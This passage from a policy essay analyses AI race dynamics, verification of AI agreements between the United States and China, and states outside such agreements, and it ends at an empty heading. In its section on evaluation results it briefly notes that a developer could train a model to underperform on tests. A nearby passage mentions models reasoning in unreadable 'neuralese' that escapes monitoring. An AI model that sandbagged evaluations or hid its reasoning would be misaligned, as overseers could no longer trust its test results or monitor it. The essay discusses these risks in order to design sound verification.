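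Convincing rivals that AI is already very dangerous might do little to slow them down. In part of their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that how fast the risk is growing matters more than how high it already is. Suppose a firm discounts future profits at 5 percent a year and faces a 5 percent yearly risk of disaster. It will take a step that adds one percentage point of risk only if the step raises profits by more than 10 percent. If the yearly risk is already 25 percent, a gain of just over 3 percent is enough, because the firm has less expected future profit to lose.

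### When more information means less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that information can make a race more dangerous even if it doesn't teach anyone how to build anything. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

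The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the second-placed team can work out how much safety it would have to give up to win. The leader must cut its own safety until the second team no longer finds giving up that much worthwhile. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

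If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team will expect to be ahead and take more care. The winner takes a large risk only if it is weak, so every other team must be even weaker. When capability varies widely, all the teams being weak is less likely than two strong teams being close together. If teams don't know even their own capability, they cannot tell whether cutting safety would help them, and the risk is lowest.

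The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, shown in the third row. Knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. Their main warning applies to hostile rivals, which the United States and China may well be. However, the teams cannot agree to slow down, so the model leaves out the main benefit advocates of disclosure hope for.

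Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by adding luck. It calls a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. When both sides' capabilities are known, the strategies in this model approach those in the earlier one as luck disappears.

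The conclusion changes when luck plays a larger part in who wins. States that see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that level, public information is safer.

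It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as more decisive when they can predict the results of research. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how long it would take to build one. AI developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power, which suggests a decisive race, but they cannot predict discoveries like the one behind o1, so luck still seems to matter.

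Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to history. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed that the two countries were close in capability, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. The cases fit the model, but few of South Africa's neighbours could have joined a nuclear race even if they had known.

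A rival that learns it is far behind may take risks to get ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that if a laggard is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderately hostile, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A more capable laggard in a more hostile rivalry may cut corners to try to gain an advantage. The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is similar. Participants took fewer risks when the possible private loss was high, but some still chose unsafe development. They had far less at stake than a government would, so the result is only suggestive.

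The leader might be able to persuade a laggard to hold back by sharing some of its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes an arrangement in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for others. The laggard benefits without having to overtake the leader, so sharing methods can support restraint if the leader chooses carefully which ones to share. If the rewards for being first are high, however, the arrangement works only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

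Bostrom returned to openness in a 2017 article that separated its forms. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably beneficial. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrived, when a leader might need to delay for safety. Three months of extra tests would use up a one-month lead but not a six-month lead. Disclosing the pace of development is mostly openness about capabilities, the form Bostrom was least sure about.

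### How closely followers trail in AI

Followers in AI have stayed close behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had put the average delay for open-weight models, from any country, at about three months. No Chinese model led Epoch's index during the period it studied. Both estimates compare released models, so they would miss a follower that had overtaken the leader in private.

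Some of this catching up may come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own model R1. One of the smaller models solved 73 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by large-scale trial and error.

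In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It claimed they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, and nobody has shown how much the three companies' models gained.

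Distillation trains one model on another model's answers, and figures about pace contain none. A developer exposes itself to distillation by selling access to its models, whether or not it publishes figures. Distillation is also better suited to catching up than to overtaking, because the copying developer learns from a model the leader has already finished. But the copying developer could use the chips and time it saved for original research.

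### Whether rivals would race anyway

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used to think that announcing milestones on the way to artificial general intelligence would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces. He also thinks the Chinese government would find out anyway, much as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not.

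Kokotajlo worries more about what would happen inside a secret project. A few dozen people might have to judge whether the most powerful AI systems were safe, while company leaders and a few officials made the important decisions. These people would have incentives to believe that they had not taken a huge risk. He wants developers to publish their internal capabilities and their arguments for safety, let employees discuss how the company uses its models, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. He thinks publishing a safety argument would help outside researchers find mistakes without speeding up a rival.

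One objection is that other American companies and developers of open models might gain more than China, because they are worse at spying. The disclosures Kokotajlo proposes could show them which research to pursue, help them attract investment and give them outputs to distil. How much this would speed them up is a central point of disagreement.

A defender of the proposal replied that a company's reasons for keeping secrets do not settle what the rules for all companies should be. Secrecy might give the leader a longer lead, but that would improve safety only if the leader spent the extra time on safety work. The defender also thought that investors and people in the industry probably know much of this information already. The public has no credible source for it and can easily dismiss it as hype.

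Kokotajlo makes a good case for openness at home, but his argument does not support disclosure as a way to slow a race between governments. If rivals are already racing as hard as they can, an announcement cannot speed them up, but reassurance cannot slow them down either. Rivals that are holding back could speed up after an announcement or slow down if reassured. China may be one of them, since Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is determined to race to superintelligence.

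Even Pruet and colleagues, who want better information about AI, acknowledge that it could make conflict either less or more likely. A state is less likely to attack or escalate if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance. But understanding its position better may also make a state confident that it can win.

### Dry tinder

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* develops the objection that chips kept under an agreement would speed up a race if the agreement collapsed. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, governments hold back improvements in AI software from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centres. The extra chips let developers build more capable models without relying on methods that are harder to understand.

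Forethought takes the AI Futures Project to estimate that ten times as much computing power would make the final stretch to superintelligence about five times faster. The stock of computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the final stretch would have taken a year in 2030, the results are dramatic:

| Year of collapse | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the final stretch | Time it would take |
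|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

These figures depend heavily on the rule behind them. The AI Futures Project gives a sixfold effect for secret projects, with a range of 3.5 to 8. Across that range, the final stretch in 2033 would last between six days and a month. The rule may also fail at such extremes, because some experiments take time no matter how many chips a project has.

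Published research would add to the danger. Plan A requires companies to publish the algorithms they discover, and an international body then decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods at once. The plan would therefore reveal much more than the pace of development, because it would show rivals how to go faster. As more countries and companies acquired enough chips, more of them could start such a race, and each might want to move first for fear of the others.

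How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Forethought points out that if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster does little extra harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a sudden acceleration, the agreement could create a new danger.

To guard against leapfrogging, Plan A proposes making each side's data centres easy for the other to destroy. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received permission from the other side. A state that cheated could lose its computing power before it finished.

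Forethought doubts that governments would act quickly enough, since a delay of a few days could be fatal, or that they would act at all. Fear of retaliation prevents attacks under nuclear deterrence, but here it could stop a state from destroying a cheat's data centres, because the state would lose its own in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the state would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

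China would probably gain from Plan A even if nobody cheated, because it would have access to the published algorithms and nearly catch up in computing power. If the agreement then collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's chips, China would be better placed to overtake the United States than before. Forethought still thinks that Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese dominance.

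Forethought leans instead towards stopping the building of chips and data centres while improving software slowly. This would leave less computing power for a sudden race. It would also be easier to reverse, because governments could allow new data centres later but would find it very hard to scrap ones that people already relied on. But better software can leak to a secret project and make its hidden chips more useful. To limit this, Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only with very large numbers of chips, and designing software to run badly on the hardware a secret project is likely to have.

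## How much a state can reveal without harming its security

A government can show that it is complying with an AI agreement by publishing records or letting inspectors in. Either could help a rival copy its AI work or find targets to attack. Two governments that want the same agreement may therefore be unable to make it, because proving compliance would expose too much.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

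In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both would save money, because inspections would reveal too much. In their account, a state could end its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but the inspectors would also learn things that are useful in a war, such as where a base is weak. They therefore find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete.

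An agreement must therefore meet two requirements. Monitoring has to detect cheating often enough to deter it, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or rearm than keep its word. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, a state in their model complies if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort soon produces a new weapon, *k* is the cost of trying, and *G* is what the state gains from the weapon compared with getting caught. *S* is the most the other side can offer for compliance, and *τ* is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. If *λ* is 20 percent, *k* is 1, *G* is 30 and *S* is 10, then *τ* must be at least 37.5 percent.

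Suppose also that monitoring good enough to detect more than 60 percent of secret efforts would show the other side how to win a war. An agreement is then possible with a detection rate between 37.5 and 60 percent. If *G* were 50, deterrence would require a detection rate of 87.5 percent, and no agreement would be safe for both states. But if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could raise the detection rate as far as they needed, and in the model they would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

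The terms of the agreement affect *G*. A few secret warheads matter more if everyone else has none than if everyone has a hundred, so a ban needs closer monitoring than a cap. By the same reasoning, a halt to frontier AI would need closer checks on chips than a slowdown would.

The arms treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this account. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the naval treaties of Washington and London needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces did require inspections, partly because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military aircraft. Britain objected to inspections. The minister in charge of its navy worried that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain could not honour its promise to help against a German attack.

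In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed unrestricted inspections to check a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, but later realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The INF treaty of 1987 relied on narrower inspections. For a Soviet missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether each departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Americans accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

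Politics mattered as well as equipment. By then Soviet leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman has since argued that political changes at home, such as a new leader, can open the way to agreements with intensive verification.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons can also cite the danger of spying.

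### The 1963 test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began discussing an end to nuclear tests in 1955. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the American government wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In a letter of December 1962, which the White House released the following January, Kennedy (1963) told Khrushchev that such inspections were essential.

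According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy and discover how far it had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver. American satellites had largely exposed that exaggeration by the end of 1961, but inspectors might still have learned other secrets.

By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told him in a message preserved in a Department of State telegram that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve", but the two sides did not resolve it.

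*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a technical expert. If instruments left 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a test, three random inspections would have a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. The governments were deciding how much doubt they could accept, and opponents of a ban could make the doubt look larger by choosing the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. For example, a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was.

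On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but stopped insisting on a ban on all tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. After 12 days of talks in Moscow that month, the three governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, so they no longer needed inspectors.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers went on testing underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to limit their arms race, though it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by covering huge training runs and leaving small experiments alone. Developers would then probably put more effort into small experiments, as the superpowers did with underground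 tests.

### What each kind of disclosure gives a rival

This table gives a rough ranking of what a state could reveal about its AI work, starting with what would help a rival's own AI developers least:

| What the state reveals | What a rival learns about compliance | What the rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Headline pace | Whether known developers say they have slowed down | A better idea of who is ahead |
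| Computing power and its use | Whether a declared site carried out a large training run | Targets, and signs of how fast the state could expand its AI work |
| Evaluation results | Whether a tested model exceeds a limit on capability | Evidence of what is possible, and of the model's weaknesses |
| Algorithms | Whether developers use banned methods | Methods to copy |
| Weights | Exactly which model the developer has built | The model itself |

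A military planner would order the list differently, because the location of a rival's chips is more useful in a war than a training method.

The overall pace of AI development is the safest thing for a state to publish, but it is also the weakest evidence. Figures on computing power are stronger evidence, but they reveal more than they seem to. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. To check compliance, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training itself. It could then work out where the other country's bottlenecks were, how quickly that country could assemble more chips, and which sites did national-security work.

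Even a series of brief totals might reveal to a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

Evaluation results are closer to what governments care about, but they are reliable only if the test is honest. A developer could train its best model to do badly on the test, or submit a weaker one. Foreign evaluators would want to keep their questions secret so the developer could not prepare for them, and the developer would not want to hand over its model.

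Some rules make sense only if someone can see the algorithms. For example, many researchers want to avoid models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read, because current models' written reasoning helps people monitor them. Testing what a model can do would not necessarily show whether it reasons this way. An inspector who examined the model's design could find out, but would also learn how to build the model.

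A state has little reason to give a rival a model's weights. The rival could run the model immediately, and an inspector can check which model a developer is using without taking a copy away.

Daley worries that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying with the agreement. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand more intrusive checks, which increases the first government's fear of spying. Better AI analysis may not help, because it can uncover more secrets as well as more cheating.

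### Four regimes for sharing research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project compared four ways of sharing research under an agreement between the United States and China. It wanted all four to let each government check the other without trusting it, keep model weights safe from foreign spies and give the public access to advanced models.

Under **total research transparency**, the public could see almost all code, algorithms and experiments. Anyone could buy computing time at the research data centres and run experiments on the latest models. Weights and much of the training data would stay inside the data centres, and a limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would slow any theft. At that rate, even a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model.

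**Filtered transparency** would put researchers behind a guarded boundary, together with American and Chinese auditors. The public would read redacted reports. But researchers could still carry many of the algorithms out in their heads when they went home.

Algorithmic security would close that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and barring them from contact with anyone outside. The two governments would then have to rely on auditors they could barely supervise.

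A halt would ban research that needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors would count chips and visit sites, but would not need to see any algorithms.

| Regime | Who could see the research | Estimated share of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors, who could leave | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors, who could not leave | 14% |
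| Halt | Nobody, as large-scale research would stop | None, as the group expects no new algorithms |

The group calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts. The first figure is below 100 percent partly because some progress comes from huge datasets, which are harder to pass on than ideas.

Suppose, for example, that declared developers make their algorithms ten times as efficient, and a secret project obtains the stated share of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Its own algorithms become 4.7 times as efficient under total transparency, 3 times under filtered transparency and 1.4 times under algorithmic security. Compared with total transparency, filtering lowers the secret project's algorithmic efficiency by about a third, and algorithmic security lowers it by about 70 percent.

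The AI Futures Project nevertheless prefers total transparency, because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If the research were secret, officials deciding whether a system is safe might have to rely on experts at the company that built it. Openness would also make it harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model. And a developer would have less reason to race for a new algorithm if its competitors could use it immediately.

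The group admits that algorithms would probably leak to secret projects. Its main remedy is for Plan A to slow the development of new algorithms, but small experiments could evade this. The group also expects leading companies and much of the US government to dislike the plan. It adds that if companies could not keep their results private, they might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

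One critic of the plan would instead make it a crime to spread advanced methods, and would post Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A commenter pointed out in reply that both governments would still learn the methods, and that they are best able to run a secret project. Keeping research from the public would stop smaller groups from using it, but would do little to reassure the American government about China.

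### A narrower regime of audits

A METR staff member, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, would welcome total transparency but does not expect it, because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The writer thinks a more limited system based on outside audits is more likely.

The writer works at METR, whose business is auditing, but considers auditing second best. Work on a METR report about the risks of AI at several companies showed what such a system would lose. METR had to justify each question in advance, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors. For months only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers, and when outside experts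 joined in, they raised many points the group had missed.

Audits could reduce the danger of spying if auditors told the other side only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think that such auditors could in principle remove the trade-off between transparency and security. In practice, each state may doubt that the auditors are impartial or fear that spies will infiltrate them, as the CIA reportedly infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq. The Chinese government would have the same suspicions about evaluators embedded in American companies.

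### Checking a declared site without exposing its contents

Equipment might do some of this work with less risk of leaks. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a way to check calculations without showing the data to the other side. It relies on cryptographic commitments, in which a computer turns a file into a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but changing even one character of the file would produce a different string.

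*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, fills in many of the details. A check would go roughly like this:

1. Simple devices on the network cables of a declared data centre record the traffic between its computers and send only the fingerprints to the other state.
2. The developer keeps the traffic itself.
3. The other state later picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer takes the matching records to a sealed facility.
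4. Computers there recalculate the fingerprints to confirm that nobody has altered the records, then run the agreed tests.
5. Only the agreed answer leaves the facility, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit.

Harack and colleagues propose that the two states build, maintain and guard this facility together. The inspecting state could bring secret tests and the developer secret data, without either seeing what the other had brought. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, the equipment would reveal only the answer to one question.

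Both states would have to trust the devices on the cables. An advanced AI chip is so complicated that examining its whole structure would destroy it, but the devices could use older, simpler chips that the two sides inspect or make together. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which protects data during a calculation and can certify what code the chip ran. Using this feature would be quicker to introduce, but the working draft's author doubts that rival states would trust chips from a commercial supplier.

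The fingerprints would also be useless if a developer could run work that bypassed the devices, so inspectors would need to check the wiring, and guards or cameras would need to watch the site continuously. For armed forces that do not want to reveal where their chips are, Harack and colleagues suggest exploring data centres in containers. Inspectors could verify a container and seal monitoring equipment inside it before the owner moved it to a secret location.

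### How ready these checks are

Nobody could use this system to enforce limits on AI training today. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on calculations in data centres cannot yet be verified, but that five years of serious work, or perhaps less, would probably be enough. They think developers could build and install the network devices in as little as several months, although the cost and difficulty at full scale are unclear. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years. Engineers still need to show that confidential computing can withstand the most capable attackers, and nobody has a complete plan for the joint facility.

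The working draft has the ambitious aim of using existing parts, installing them within weeks or months, and spending less than 10 percent of the value of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent. But it also asks readers for help with basic questions, including what amount of hidden work would matter and how to tell cheating from a malfunction. If inspectors checked five million records a day and one in a million failed by accident, they would see about 1,800 mismatches a year from an honest state. The two sides would need an agreed way to investigate these mismatches without revealing everything or accusing each other.

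Daley thinks no one has proved that such a system could show compliance without revealing other secrets to a state determined to extract them. He wants experts from both countries to test what each device detects and leaks before treaty negotiations begin. An international group of scientists did similar work on nuclear tests, and its methods became part of a global monitoring system, but this took two decades. AI negotiators would need results much sooner. The checks themselves would also need to be quick, because discovering a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the model would be too late for a warning.

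### Why undeclared sites stay hidden

A state must declare a site before any of this equipment can be installed there. Even a perfect record of every calculation at 100 declared data centres would not show what happened in an undeclared 101st. According to Harack and colleagues, a state can show what a known team is doing, but it can hardly prove that no other team exists. Chip counts at declared sites help detect undeclared ones only indirectly, by showing how many known chips are unaccounted for.

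Searching for undeclared sites also makes the trade-off worse. At a declared data centre, the owner can move other secrets out before the inspectors arrive. A search for hidden chips might take inspectors into a missile base or an intelligence headquarters, and sealed computers cannot stop them from seeing what else is in the building. American negotiators gave up their demand for unlimited searches to get the INF treaty. An AI agreement without such searches would rely largely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers to find undeclared sites.

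## States outside the agreement

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, published their pace and checked each other's data centres, nearly every other state would still have promised nothing. The last premise of the argument for disclosure is that none of these states would take the lead or host the work that the two powers had given up. How likely this is to hold depends largely on which states stay out and where they get their chips.

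### Four positions outside an agreement

A rival great power that stayed out could defeat an agreement on its own. No agreement to limit frontier AI exists yet, but China would be that power if the United States and its allies made one without it. An agreement without the United States would be weaker still. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent.

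A middle power such as Germany or France has enough money and researchers to consider building its own frontier model, but probably not enough to do it alone. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 AI chips, roughly a thirtieth of the number at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

A state that hosts data centres for foreign companies matters even if it has no frontier developer of its own, because a foreign company could do work there that its home government had banned. The United Arab Emirates is a leading example. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026.

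Sanctioned states such as Russia and Iran cannot legally buy advanced American chips, so they have to smuggle them, rent them abroad or use weaker ones. A criminal group has the same problem, and also needs somewhere to run a data centre without the police noticing. No criminal group is publicly known to have trained a frontier model.

| Position | Example | AI computing power | Main source of chips |
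|---|---|---|---|
| Rival great power | China | 231,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters | Imports, smuggling and its own factories |
| Middle power | Germany, France | 79,000 in known clusters for the whole G7 without the United States | American companies |
| Host | United Arab Emirates | 200 megawatts planned for 2026, enough for about 130,000 H100s | American companies |
| Sanctioned state | Russia, Iran | Unclear | Smugglers and middlemen |

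Abecassis and colleagues take the cluster figures from Epoch AI. The figures are for October 2025, when the American figure was 1,079,000. They leave out many chips, so they are more useful for comparing countries than as totals.

### Why openness by the leaders reassures outsiders less

Under an agreement, the United States and China would report publicly to each other on the pace of their AI development. A state outside the agreement could read both countries' figures without having to report its own. The United States and China would have to learn about that state's work from spies, satellites and chip records.

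A state outside the agreement may also fear exclusion more than a race. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness. If the state relies on American or Chinese AI, the supplier could copy its data, withhold the best models or cut off service. If it avoids foreign AI, it may fall behind economically and militarily. Proof that both powers had slowed down would make the risk of falling behind less urgent, but a state that relied on foreign AI would be just as dependent on its supplier.

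Restraint also makes catching up cheaper. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $500 million in 2025 to $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, though it warns that the method behind these figures is unreliable. If the leaders stopped at the 2026 level and the computing needed to match it fell by two thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a matching run would cost about $41 million by 2029, which dozens of governments could afford. However, much of the improvement in training methods that reduces the computing needed comes from the leaders' own research, so the cost would probably fall more slowly once they had stopped.

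A slowdown gives outside states that do original research a much better chance to catch up than it gives states that mostly copy the leaders, while a halt gives both an opportunity. Suppose an outsider is 24 months behind, measured in the leaders' normal progress, and moves at 60 percent of their normal pace. If the leaders slow to 40 percent and the outsider's pace doesn't depend on theirs, it draws level in ten years. But if half of its speed comes from copying them, their slowdown reduces its pace to 42 percent, and catching up would take a century. If the leaders stop, this same outsider still advances at 30 percent and catches up in under seven years.

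### What the leaders could do without an outsider's consent

Chip sellers can set conditions even if the buyer's government has not signed the agreement. They could require the buyer to declare where the chips are, leave location checks switched on, admit inspectors and not resell the chips. A buyer that refused would have to find another seller or go without. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that planned European data centres depend on hardware sold largely by American companies. Such conditions would work best on middle powers and host states, many of them American allies. They would have little effect on China, which makes some of its own chips, or on sanctioned states, which are already cut off from legal sales.

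Governments also use chip sales for other purposes. The United States relaxed its limits on AI chips for the Emirates after they supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline shown alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If host states can get chips by offering military or diplomatic support, they have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for them.

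Companies that rent out computing power could report large customers to their home governments. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. This would cover American-owned data centers abroad, but not those that a local company owned and operated. Customers could also avoid being reported by splitting their work among companies. If reports were required only above 10,000 chips, a customer could rent 5,000 from each of four companies and appear in no reports. To detect this, companies would have to report smaller customers too, and governments would have to combine the reports.

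MIRI's proposed agreement would go further, treating outsiders much as governments now treat states that seek nuclear weapons. Members would try to deny outsiders chips and suppress smuggling. The MIRI researcher expects that members would also demand monitoring of outsiders' AI infrastructure and back that demand with the same threat of force they would use against a member that cheated. Outsiders would therefore face much the same transparency demands as members, though they could still run existing models on monitored chips. The proposal relies more on pressure than on reward.

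Pressure is least effective against groups with little left to lose. One critic of the plan asked how it would stop a Latin American drug cartel. Cartels are rich, interested in unusual weapons and hard for governments to defeat, and a ban might give them unwanted chips to buy and unemployed researchers to hire. The MIRI researcher replied that chips would still have legal buyers, because people could keep using today's models. The leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and the researcher expects social pressure and government action to keep most of them from joining criminals. The researcher conceded that the problem is not trivial.

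A cartel would struggle to hide a large project by itself. Buying 10,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, and running them would take about 15 megawatts, enough for satellites to detect the site. The cartel would need officials in the host country to protect it, so that country's government would be the natural target for pressure. Stealing a finished model would be much easier for a criminal group than training one.

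### Access in exchange for inspection

An outsider might accept inspections if it got something valuable in return. Suppose a middle power thinks its own project has a 20 percent chance of success, values success at 100 and would have to spend 10, so the project's expected value is 10. If a leader offers access to its models worth 15 in exchange for dropping the project and admitting inspectors, the middle power should accept. But if it sees a 50 percent chance that the leader will later cut it off, the offer is worth only 7.5 and the middle power should build its own model.

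The United States may find it hard to make such an offer believable. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from CEIAS, an institute in Bratislava, Veronika Blablová thinks that fast-changing American policies, such as brief export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, may make China look like the more predictable partner. A shared data centre, partly staffed by the middle power's own engineers, would be harder to cut off than a subscription.

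A state that stays outside an agreement may still accept some inspection, as India did with its nuclear programme. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after its nuclear test in 1974 the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had agreed to put its civilian reactors under international inspection, but inspectors still had no access to its military sites. A similar bargain on AI might open a country's commercial data centres to inspectors while leaving its armed forces free to run a secret project.

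### Joint development by middle powers

Middle powers could instead try to escape dependency together. In a blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers" and propose that they build frontier models jointly. The blueprint's 29 contributors include people from such states, among them the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, formerly the Indian government's principal scientific adviser.

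The partners would share computing power, researchers and specialised data through a few central laboratories. The blueprint cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as models. By the blueprint's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of them now work for American companies, so the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

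Computing power is a greater difficulty. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they would hold more than six times as many chips as all known clusters in the G7 outside the United States held in October 2025, but fewer than Colossus 2 alone held in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues think existing and planned capacity could produce a frontier model within a few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. They hope to save money by choosing research that does not require matching American scale.

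The blueprint offers transparency mainly to members, who would regularly share research findings and jointly own the methods they developed. Some of those methods would remain industrial secrets. The blueprint does not propose reports to the United States or China. Several governments with different interests would supervise the work, so no one government could easily turn it into a military project without the others finding out. A single joint project would also be easier for outsiders to watch than half a dozen national ones.

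The partnership would be a third competitor alongside the United States and China. It would aim to reach the frontier and then "track or even surpass" it, which would be easier if those countries slowed down. They would have a new reason to speed up if the partnership stayed outside their agreement. By joining and reporting its computing power, the partnership could give middle powers access to AI without creating a new race.

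### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

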